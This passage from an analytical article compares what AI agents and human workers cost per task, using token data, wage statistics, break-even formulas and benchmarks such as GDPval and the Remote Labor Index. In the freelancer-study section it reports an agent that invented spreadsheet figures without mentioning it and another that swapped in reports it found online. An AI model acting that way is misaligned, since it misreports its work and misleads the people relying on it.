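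Buyers control part of their bill. Astra has several effort settings, which determine how long it works on a problem. The average task cost 82 cents at the lowest setting and $3.26 at the highest. Choosing a smaller model saves more. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis found the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash matched Terra's score for 18% of the cost, and a task on Fable 5.1 cost 42 times as much as one on Luna. A firm that sends every job to the top model pays that difference even on jobs Luna could do.

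### Why agents use so many tokens

Agents have probably done more than anything else to raise the number of tokens per task, because they use so many more tokens than chats do. Bai and colleagues traced token use in their tests on 500 software faults. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a fault in astropy, a software library for astronomers, in 31 rounds of generating text, using a tool and receiving the result.

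The first round was mostly planning, so output tokens made up most of its cost. In round 10 the agent opened a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the fault. It wrote another script in round 17 and ran tests in round 23. In round 28 it reran the tests and deleted its temporary files, and in round 31 it summarised the repair.

Every tool call added to the bill in two ways. Its result was first billed as new input, without the discount for cached text, which caused the sharp jumps in cost from one round to the next. The result then stayed in the history, so the model processed whatever the agent read in round 10 another 21 times, at the cheaper cached rate.

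Retries make a run longer. Across the 500 faults, Sonnet 4.5 used a third of its rounds to write and correct the fix, and 30% to search the code beforehand. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs at each fault by cost, the agent returned to files it had already opened or edited much more often in the expensive ones. In the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats.

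The extra work rarely helped. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Agents also seem to be slow to stop when they can't fix a fault. All eight models failed on the same 100 faults, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per fault for GPT-5, but about two million for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. A firm that estimates its cost per attempt from successful runs will therefore set its budget too low.

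The choice of model made a large difference here too. Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per fault than GPT-5, and Kimi K2 had the lowest success rate of the eight models. These models are from 2025, and some newer ones use fewer tokens. On Artificial Analysis's coding tests, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Predicting the cost of a single job is hard for people and for models. Software developers had sorted the 500 faults by how long a professional would need to fix them. About 7% of the faults rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average fault rated at over an hour. Bai and colleagues also had each agent inspect the code and estimate its own token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 at best, so the estimates accounted for no more than about 15% of the variation. Making the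 estimate cost about a third as much as the task itself for Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much as the task for two older Sonnet models.

Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Smith (*How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, 2026) that this is "the fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing", which may help explain why so few companies charge for AI by result. The problem is smaller for a buyer with many similar jobs, because expensive and cheap runs average out over a month. The most publicised budget overruns have come from growth in the number of jobs, which doesn't average out.

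### The companies with the largest bills

The best-known case is Uber, which encouraged its engineers to use AI coding tools as much as possible, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, and ranked the engineers by usage on internal leaderboards. Its 2026 budget for these tools ran out in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already" (Bratton, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*).

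Running out of budget shows only that spending exceeded the forecast. In *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*, Orosa gives second-hand figures of about $2,000 a month for a heavy user and roughly 5,000 engineers. If all of them had been heavy users, the bill would have been $120 million a year, or 3.5% of the $3.4 billion that Uber spent on research and development in 2025. Each heavy user would cost $24,000 a year, far less than an American software engineer earns.

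It is harder to tell whether Uber got its money's worth. In May, when asked about the connection between AI use and better features for customers, chief operating officer Andrew Macdonald said, "That link is not there yet." A usage leaderboard rewards people for using more tokens, so some of the spending was probably waste. Rogelberg reports that by August Uber had improved its caching, changed its default model and started showing engineers what their sessions cost. Naga wrote that the cost per token had fallen while the number of employees using the most advanced tools had quadrupled. He didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing overall, so the total cost may still have gone up.

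The claim that AI costs more than staff comes largely from Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". He gave no figures, and PC Gamer pointed out that he didn't specify whether he meant the total or the cost of a given amount of work. His team works on applied deep learning, so its computing costs probably include training and testing models, which no number of extra employees could do by hand.

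Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, mentions a Stockholm software engineer who thinks he spends more on Claude than he earns in salary, and a few people with monthly bills above $150,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base pay, partly to recruit them.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to *Research acceleration* (2026), which would be $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI runs its own models, so it doesn't actually pay these amounts, and the computing presumably costs it less.

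Use had grown extremely fast. Tunguz, a technology investor, read from an OpenAI chart that the median researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March and more than $600 by mid-August. A further rise to $2,400 by October fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Use also grew outside research. OpenAI found that the median employee's output tokens rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026.

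The 40-fold increase between March and August came from researchers giving more work to agents. List prices can't explain it, since OpenAI held the price of its leading model level in June and then cut it. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.14 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 for October.

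Between August and October, running time rose 1.8-fold and spending rose about fourfold, so an hour of agent time seems to have become about twice as expensive. A likely reason is the arrival of the more expensive GPT-6 Astra in September. Dividing median spending of $2,400 by the mean of 5.7 agent workdays gives about $420 per workday, or $53 an hour. That is probably too low, because a few very heavy users would pull mean spending well above the median. The true cost of an hour of agent time is disputed, and an agent may get more or less done in that hour than a person would.

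A company can show that AI is more expensive than labour only by comparing the cost of the same work done both ways, and none of these companies has published such a comparison. An airline can spend more on fuel than on pilots, but that doesn't mean it would save money by hiring more pilots and buying less fuel. OpenAI's researchers still have their jobs, and each now directs several agents as well. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. They weren't spending their own money, but their answer suggests they think the agents are worth the cost.

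The cases mostly show heavy users buying more AI, but they don't show that all of it was worth buying. Even if an agent is cheaper than a person on most tasks, the last few thousand dollars of a large bill may go to repeated file searches, or to using a top model for work a small one could do. Such waste is most likely where the people running the agents never see the bill, and less likely in a two-person firm where the founder pays it.

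## What does a finished task cost from a person and from an AI?

The companies with the largest AI bills haven't published what the same work would cost if people did it, but official wage data and a little algebra give a reasonable estimate for a single task.

### What an hour of entry-level work costs

The US government surveys employers about pay but doesn't publish separate figures for beginners, so the table uses the lower percentiles to estimate what beginners earn. A quarter of the people in an occupation earn less than the 25th percentile. Many are probably new to the work, though some are experienced people in places where pay is low. The figures are hourly and come from the latest survey, for May 2025. The last column adds benefits and payroll taxes.

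| Occupation | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | Loaded labour cost at the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing specialists | $20.86 | $28.05 | $37.87 | $41.70 |
| Sales representatives (non-technical goods) | $18.79 | $24.27 | $34.65 | $32.20 |
| Telemarketers | $13.00 | $14.25 | $17.04 | $18.90 |
| Computer programmers | $27.75 | $36.47 | $48.26 | $52.70 |
| Software developers | $39.64 | $50.58 | $65.38 | $73.10 |

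The marketing wages come from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 13-1161.00*, and the two sales rows come from its *National Wages 41-4012.00* and *National Wages 41-9041.00*. The programmer and developer figures come from OrbytJobs and OfficeBlues, which republish the government survey. The programmers' hourly rates are annual pay divided by the survey's standard year of 2,080 hours. The survey counts only about 92,000 programmers but 1.7 million software developers, so a firm that wants a junior to write code may well have to pay the developer's rate.

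Location affects pay about as much as experience does. Marketing specialists earned an average of $68.44 an hour around San Jose and $29.65 in rural Kansas, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*.

Loaded labour cost is wages plus benefits, which include paid leave, bonuses, insurance, pension contributions and the employer's payroll taxes. It equals the wage divided by the share of the total that goes on wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts benefits at 32.7% of the total for management, business and financial jobs, the group that includes marketing specialists. That leaves 67.3% for wages, so a wage of $28.05 becomes a loaded cost of about $41.70 ($28.05 ÷ 0.673). Benefits make up 30.8% of the total in professional jobs such as programming, and 24.7% in sales.

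These shares are averages for each group, and the share is smaller for low-paid workers. Across private employers, benefits are only about 18% of the cost of a worker at the 10th wage percentile, so a junior telemarketer probably costs nearer $17 an hour than $19. But the official figures leave out recruitment, training, a desk and the time managers spend on new employees, which can be considerable.

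These numbers leave out freelancers, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers only employees. A freelancer pays for her own insurance and holidays, and she isn't paid for the hours she spends looking for clients. If she can bill for two of every three hours she works, she needs to charge about $63 an hour to match the junior marketer's $41.70. That can still be a good deal for a small firm, because it pays her only when it has work for her.

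### How wages have moved since 2023

The 25th-percentile wage for marketing specialists was $25.40 in May 2023, so it rose by about 10% in two years, while the median rose by 5.5%. OrbytJobs repeats the government's warning against treating such comparisons as wage growth, because each estimate pools three years of responses and the methods change.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) is a better guide because it removes the effect of people moving between occupations and industries. It is the nearest thing to a quality-adjusted price for labour. Its quarterly figures compound to wage rises from June 2024 to June 2026 of 5.5% in sales, 6.3% in management, business and finance, and 7.3% in professional jobs. In the second year, private-sector wages rose by 3.1% but fell by 0.4% after adjusting for inflation. Before that adjustment, the cost of benefits rose by 3.8%,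 and of health benefits by 6%.

Programmers' pay is harder to interpret. Their median weekly earnings were $1,889 in 2023, $1,836 in 2024 and $2,043 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a government series. A dip followed by an 11% jump looks more like the effect of a small sample than a real change in the market. Wagedex calculates that the published median for programmers rose by 16% between May 2019 and May 2025, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation. Much of that period came before AI could write useful code, so AI can't fully explain the slower growth.

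These wages rose by 5% to 7% over two years. If the price of a fixed level of AI ability fell at the 71% a year that Zhang and colleagues measured, it fell by about 92% over the same period. Nearly all of the change in the cost ratio therefore came from the fall in AI prices.

### From an hour to a task

The cost of a task is the loaded hourly cost multiplied by the time it takes. At the 25th percentile, $30 buys 34 minutes of a programmer's time, 43 minutes of a marketing specialist's, 56 minutes of a sales representative's or an hour and a half of a telemarketer's. So $30 is a plausible cost for a small bug fix or a short product email.

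It may be low, because nobody spends every paid hour on tasks. If the programmer spends a quarter of the day on meetings and messages, $30 buys only 26 minutes of bug fixing.

People also make mistakes. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) sets out a theoretical model of how a firm divides tasks between people and AI. It counts errors, absence and staff turnover against people, and risks to reliability, legal compliance and reputation against AI. Suppose a senior colleague spends $3 checking each piece of a junior's work, and one piece in ten has to be done again. The $30 task then costs (30 + 3) ÷ 0.9, or about $37. A comparison that includes checking for the AI but not for the junior overstates the AI's relative cost.

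### One attempt, with a person as the fallback

Let c be the cost per attempt, v the review cost, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, and H what a person would cost for the same task, including any checking. The firm tries the AI once, someone reviews the result, and a person does the job from scratch if it isn't good enough:

> expected cost = c + v + (1 − p)H

Without AI the firm would pay H every time, so AI saves money when

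> c + v < pH

If a person can do a task for $30, and an AI attempt costs $1, takes $3 to review and succeeds 70% of the time, the expected cost of using the AI is 1 + 3 + 0.3 × 30, or $13. The firm saves $17, and $9 of the $13 pays people to redo the AI's failed work. If review costs $15, the total rises to $25 and the saving falls to $5. At $20, or about 23 minutes of the junior programmer's time, the firm saves nothing.

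| Change | Expected cost, $3 review | Expected cost, $15 review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.00 | $25.00 |
| AI price falls tenfold | $12.10 | $24.10 |
| Review cost halves | $11.50 | $17.50 |
| Success rate rises from 70% to 90% | $7.00 | $19.00 |

A tenfold fall in the AI's price saves the firm 90 cents, the cost of one minute of the junior programmer's time. If the price falls 3- to 5-fold a year, which seems realistic for office work, a tenfold fall would take around a year and a half to two years. Raising the success rate by three percentage points would save the same amount.

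Price cuts matter much more while AI is expensive. If an attempt had cost $10, the expected cost would have been $22, and a tenfold cut would have saved $9. The next tenfold cut would save 90 cents, and the one after that 9 cents. Lower prices still help with long agent runs that cost several dollars each. For a short email that costs a cent to draft, the AI's price no longer matters, because nearly all the cost is in reading and fixing the draft.

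*Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* (Solovey, 2026), an article for the cloud-cost company DoiT, cites a finding that senior engineers spent 4.3 minutes reviewing an AI suggestion and 1.2 minutes reviewing code written by a person. At a median software developer's loaded cost of about $94 an hour, those reviews cost $6.80 and $1.90. The evidence is third-hand and covers single suggestions, so it's a rough guide at best, but it suggests that $3 may be too low for reviewing code.

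Rearranging the break-even condition shows that AI saves money only if H is above (c + v)/p, which is $5.71 when review costs $3. For a 43-minute task, that is what a contractor would charge at $8 an hour, assuming the contractor's work needs no checking. If review costs $15, the break-even hourly rate rises to $32. A firm that already sends this work to contractors in a lower-wage country therefore has less to gain from AI than one that pays American wages, and it may gain nothing if the AI's work is slow to check.

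The formula leaves out setup costs. Someone has to write the instructions, connect the AI to the firm's files and test it. Banerjee and colleagues spread these fixed costs over the number of times the firm uses the system. If setup takes $500 of someone's time, a firm that saves $17 per task recovers the money after 30 tasks, and one that saves $5 per task recovers it after 100. A task that comes up twice a year may not be worth automating, however low the token price.

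In the simplest version of their model, the firm gives the whole task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lowest cost after allowing for risk. As the AI's cost gradually falls, nothing changes until it drops below the human cost, and then the whole task moves to the AI at once. Real firms probably switch less abruptly, because they have contracts and habits and don't know p precisely. Still, the model gives one reason why steadily falling prices may not produce steady changes in who does the work.

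The formula overstates the cost of using AI by assuming that every failed attempt has to be redone from scratch. A failed attempt is often partly right, and repairing it may cost $10 where starting again would cost $30. The expected cost would then be $7. But whoever repairs it has to understand it first, and sometimes starting again is quicker.

### When retrying helps

When the AI fails, the firm can run it again instead of handing the task to a person. If the attempts are independent and the reviewer always spots a good result, each finished task costs (c + v)/p on average. In the example this is $4 ÷ 0.7, or $5.71, less than half the cost of one attempt with a human fallback. The break-even condition is the same as before, because (c + v)/p is below H exactly when c + v is below pH. So if the first attempt was worth making, each retry is too.

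That conclusion holds only if each attempt is independent. Suppose the model has a 70% success rate because it always succeeds on seven tasks in ten and always fails on the other three. A second attempt then adds $4 for each of those three tasks and raises the average cost per task from $13 to $14.20, whereas with independent attempts it would have lowered the average to $7.90. A firm that retried until it succeeded would never finish those three tasks.

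In practice, failures tend to repeat, as they did on the 100 software faults that none of the eight models Bai and colleagues tested could fix. Solovey reports results from a consultancy's run of tau-bench, a test in which an AI handles simulated customer-service requests. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 64% of single attempts. If its attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on about 3% of the tasks, but it did so on 34%. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58% of single attempts, which implies about 1% for eight in a row, but the actual figure was 22%. This was one test by one firm, but gaps that large are hard to put down to chance. A model tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time, so rerunning it changes little.

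Clustered failures can also be useful to a firm that learns to recognise them. In the seven-in-ten example, a firm that knew which three tasks the model would fail could give them straight to a person and save the $4 it now wastes on each. It could also stop reviewing the seven that always work. The average cost would fall from $13 to $9.70 with no change in the model or its price. No firm will sort its tasks that perfectly, but even knowing roughly which tasks the model fails is probably worth more than the next price cut.

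### Errors that nobody catches

Reviewers miss things. Solovey adds a term for this, the share of tasks in which an error slips through (L) multiplied by the cost of cleaning it up (K):

> expected cost = c + v + (1 − p)H + LK

If 2% of tasks contain an error that costs $200 to fix, errors add an average of $4 to the cost of each task. That is four times the cost of the AI attempt, and it isn't included in the AI bill.

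In Solovey's worked example, an airline's AI agent makes refunds and changes bookings without supervision. Solovey assumes that an attempt costs 22 cents with GPT-5.5 and 30 cents with Claude Opus 4.8, and that each breach of the airline's rules costs $25. In the consultancy's test, GPT-5.5 broke the rules on nine tasks in 100 and Opus on four. With the success rates from the same test, the total cost per correct task is $2.63 for GPT-5.5 and $1.47 for Opus. In a coding example with no cleanup costs, a newer OpenAI model costs half as much as the alternative. The ranking depends on the cost of a mistake, which varies between businesses far more than token prices do.

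A quicker check costs less but lets more errors through. If the firm in the $3-review example skipped review and used whatever the AI produced, it would pay $1 per task plus 0.3 × K for the mistakes. That is less than $13 as long as a mistake costs less than $40. Skipping the check may be sensible for a social media post that few people will read. But a single mistake in an invoice or in a change to the code that handles payments could cost more than the firm saved on a hundred tasks.

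### Longer tasks

The success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, because there are more chances to go wrong. As a simple model, suppose each hour's worth of human work carries a 10% chance of an error that ruins the result. The success rate is then 0.9 raised to the number of hours, which is 90% for a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 12% for a twenty-hour task.

Suppose also that the AI and the review together cost 13% of what the person costs, as in the $3-review example, whatever the length of the task. AI then stops saving money on tasks longer than about 19 hours, where its success rate falls below 13%. Cutting the AI's price tenfold raises that limit only to about 22 hours, while cutting the error rate tenfold, from 10% an hour to 1%, raises it to about 200 hours.

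The model is too pessimistic in some ways, because agents can notice and correct their own mistakes, and a firm can split a long job into pieces and check each one. But splitting the job also takes someone's time, which should be included in v.

### Cost-of-pass and the human expert

Erol and colleagues used real models and test questions to compare the cost of AI with the cost of a person. For each question, they calculated their cost-of-pass, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Averaging the success rates across questions first can give a misleading result. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on one question and 10% on another averages 50%, which suggests two attempts per success. It actually needs an average of 1.1 attempts for the first question and 10 for the second.

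They then estimated what a qualified expert would cost by multiplying a rate of pay by the time needed. For questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they took the time from the rules, which allow three hours for 15 questions. For each question, they used the cost of the AI or the expert, whichever was lower. If a model had no chance of answering correctly, they used the expert's cost.

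Here are some of the averages per question when a buyer has one model and an expert to choose from:

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.22 | $25.38 | $14.67 |
| GPT-4o | $0.17 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.22 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.11 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

GPT-4o mini cost less than $1 per million tokens, so nearly all of its $14.67 total on the AIME questions must be the expert's pay for the ones it couldn't do. The reasoning model o1 cost far more per token but brought the total down to $2.85 because it left much less for the expert to do. On school mathematics, which all the models could handle, o1 had no such advantage, and its total was the same as GPT-4o mini's. These models are old, but the results fit the formulas, which predict that a higher token price is worth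 paying when it prevents expensive failures.

Erol and colleagues also tracked how the lowest available cost changed as new models came out between May 2024 and February 2025. It halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the AIME. Gundlach and colleagues cite these results as yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold. Much of the fall came from models taking over questions that had previously needed the expert, so these rates don't measure the price of AI alone. The halving times come from a fitted curve that levels off at a floor, so they describe how fast the cost approached that floor and can't safely be projected forward. On the science and school-level questions, the cost dropped sharply with the first few models and then flattened.

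For ordinary work, all of these costs are probably too low. The method assumes that the buyer already knows which questions each model can answer, and it leaves out the cost of checking the answers. A computer can check a competition problem because it has one right answer, but a sales email has no answer key. The method also assumes that the human expert is almost always right, which makes human work look cheaper than it is. A small firm comparing AI with a junior employee is unlikely to get such accurate work from that employee.

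The study also tested whether a buyer could get better results from a cheaper model by spending more on each question. Majority voting, which runs the model three or four times and takes the most common answer, saved nothing on any of the six sets of questions. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer cut the cost by 25% on the science questions and 7% on a test of social bias, but saved nothing on the other four. Telling it to estimate how many tokens it needed and stay within that budget cut the cost by 67% on school mathematics and 50% on science, but by almost nothing on MATH-500. By comparison, adding reasoning models to the buyer's options cut the cost by 74% on MATH-500 and 81% on the AIME.

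## How does AI compare with paid professionals across occupations?

Most paid work has no answer key, so researchers have had to measure AI's success rate on ordinary jobs by comparing its work with professionals' work on the same tasks. The success rate ranges from 1% to 71%, depending on the test and the model.

### Freelancers and agents on the same 16 tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, picked five skills that matter in most computer-based jobs: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They put together 16 tasks that use these skills, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. For each task, they hired three experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and let them use any software they liked. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands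 running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Programs then graded the results against checkpoints.

The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or 4% and 10% of the freelancers' price. On tasks that people and agents both completed correctly, the agents took 88% less time. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

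The agent costs are per attempt and exclude human checking. Some of the failures would have been hard to spot. In one task, an agent couldn't extract figures from images of bills, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers and didn't mention the problem. In another task, an agent had trouble reading the company reports that the user had supplied, and used versions it found online instead. A reviewer can reject a corrupt file at a glance, but has to go back to the bills to catch invented figures, which adds to the cost of review because it may take nearly as long as typing them in.

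Some of the freelancers used AI themselves. Those who used it for single steps, such as getting ideas for a logo, worked 24% faster than those without it. Those who gave it the whole task were 18% slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging. They also tended to be less expert at the task, so AI may not explain the whole difference. Manus had failed one data analysis task. When a person found the right files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, 69% faster than a person working alone.

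These models are now several generations old, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well agents perform in late 2026. Agents still cost far less per attempt than freelancers.

### Blind grading by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more occupations and uses human judges. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a written request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The scores come from 220 of these tasks, which on average take a professional 6.7 hours, worth $361 at median wages.

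The graders were other professionals from the same occupation. They saw the request and files, and ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the work. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally included its name in its output. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some of the result reflects personal taste.

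In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. OpenAI's own GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports that the figure had reached 70.9% by December 2025, apparently for GPT-5.2.

A later variant, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, uses the same 220 tasks but rates models by comparing their work with that of other models. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first, with a rating of 1890. These ratings help a buyer choose between models, but they don't show how often a model matches a professional. In September, Artificial Analysis found that among newer models, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fewer turns usually make an attempt cheaper, but the attempt is a tiny part of the total cost of these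 tasks.

### From 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated costs with the same formula as for one attempt with a person as the fallback. If the AI's cost is simply compared with the professional's pay, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, or about 76 cents against $361. But graders needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work for the first time, which is worth $86. With a 39% win rate, the expected cost is:

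> $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

That is only 1.18 times cheaper than the professional alone, a saving of 15%.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, AI cost only | Times cheaper, one reviewed attempt, then a person | Times cheaper, retrying until the work is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
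| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A number below 1 means that using the AI costs more than working without it. GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but it was the only one that raised overall costs.

The last column assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too pessimistic about the AI, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. It may also be too optimistic, since models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

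Because the AI costs so little, it saves money if its success rate is higher than the review cost divided by the person's cost, which here is $86 ÷ $361, or 24%. If the same person would do the review and the work, the wage cancels out and the ratio depends only on how long each takes. For example, if checking takes a quarter as long as doing the job, the AI has to succeed more than a quarter of the time to save money.

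A 70.9% success rate is well above that. If an attempt cost $1, the expected cost would be about $192, a saving of 47%, with $86 of it paying for review and $105 for redoing rejected work.

The study calculated these savings rather than timing professionals who worked this way. The freelancers in Wang and colleagues' study who tried something similar got slower. The estimate also leaves out the cost of checking the professional's work and of serious mistakes.

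GPT-5's win rate understates how often its work is usable. OpenAI asked other experts to review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of the losing work as unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example by insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In 23% of cases they preferred the AI's version. The most common rating was usable but weaker than the professional's work. For a buyer who only needs something usable, GPT-5's success rate was therefore about 82%, which lowers the expected cost from $307 to about $151. A firm that would otherwise give the job to a junior, rather than to someone with 14 years' experience, may well need only usable work.

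Better instructions also helped. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check the layout before submitting them. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, which is worth about $18 on a $361 task.

### Complete freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses whole projects with known prices. The researchers bought examples of past work from freelancers, mostly through Upwork. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the time and price the freelancer reported. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, while the median time was 11.5 hours and the median price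 was $200. The averages work out to about $22 an hour, less than half the rate in GDPval's estimates.

Three evaluators compared the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether it was at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Unlike GDPval's graders, they knew which version was the freelancer's. They agreed with one another 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every submission fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of submissions at random would agree about as often.

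The best agent in the first round, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were mostly among the cheaper projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, images for logos and advertisements, report writing and collecting data from websites.

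Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much a buyer would save on the 240 projects by using AI wherever it succeeded for less money and freelancers for the rest. They call this saving "autoflation". Like Erol and colleagues' estimates, it assumes that the buyer already knows what the AI can do, so it is an upper limit. In 2025 it was still close to zero.

Scores have risen quickly since then. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 8.3% of the projects and Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 21.3% for the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

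Some of the early rise came from giving the agents more resources. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a spending limit of $30 per project for the original tests. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also supplied more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision.

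The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge's scores matched the human scores on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which agents still did badly. A firm that saves money on review by having one AI check another would probably accept a lot of work that its clients would reject.

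### Why the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 apparently reached 70.9% on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of those projects but scored 68.6% on a test of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

The type of work probably affects AI's success more than its length does. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects. A model in which every extra hour adds the same risk of failure doesn't fit such a mixed set of work. The AI models still couldn't transcribe music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they finished some coding in minutes that would take a person hours. GDPval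 consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many freelance projects involve video, audio or 3D design.

GDPval also gives the AI unusually complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Neither test includes conversations with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

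Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's review, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the AI has to gather much of the context itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements in the scoring guides. A piece of work can meet two thirds of its requirements and still be unacceptable. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

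The two benchmarks also define success differently. On GDPval, the AI's work has to beat a professional's, so flawed work can win if the professional's is worse, and work that a client would happily use can lose. On the Remote Labor Index, the work has to satisfy a client as delivered, so a project with one corrupt file out of ten can fail, although a real client might just ask for that file again.

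### Which success rate to use

For a self-contained document with full instructions, 70% is a reasonable starting point, and the newest models probably do better.

For a complete freelance project, the success rate is lower and the AI's own cost matters again. If review costs $20, the AI needs at least these success rates to save money:

| Price of the project | AI spends $50 | AI spends $150 |
|---|---|---|
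| $200 (the median) | 35% | 85% |
| $632.60 (the average) | 11% | 27% |

Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, would save money in every case except the $200 project with $150 of AI use. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21%, would save money only on the larger project, and only if they spent closer to $50 than $150. The best agents of October 2025 wouldn't have saved money in any of the four cases. A firm may do better than these averages by, for example, using AI only for logos and hiring freelancers for animation.

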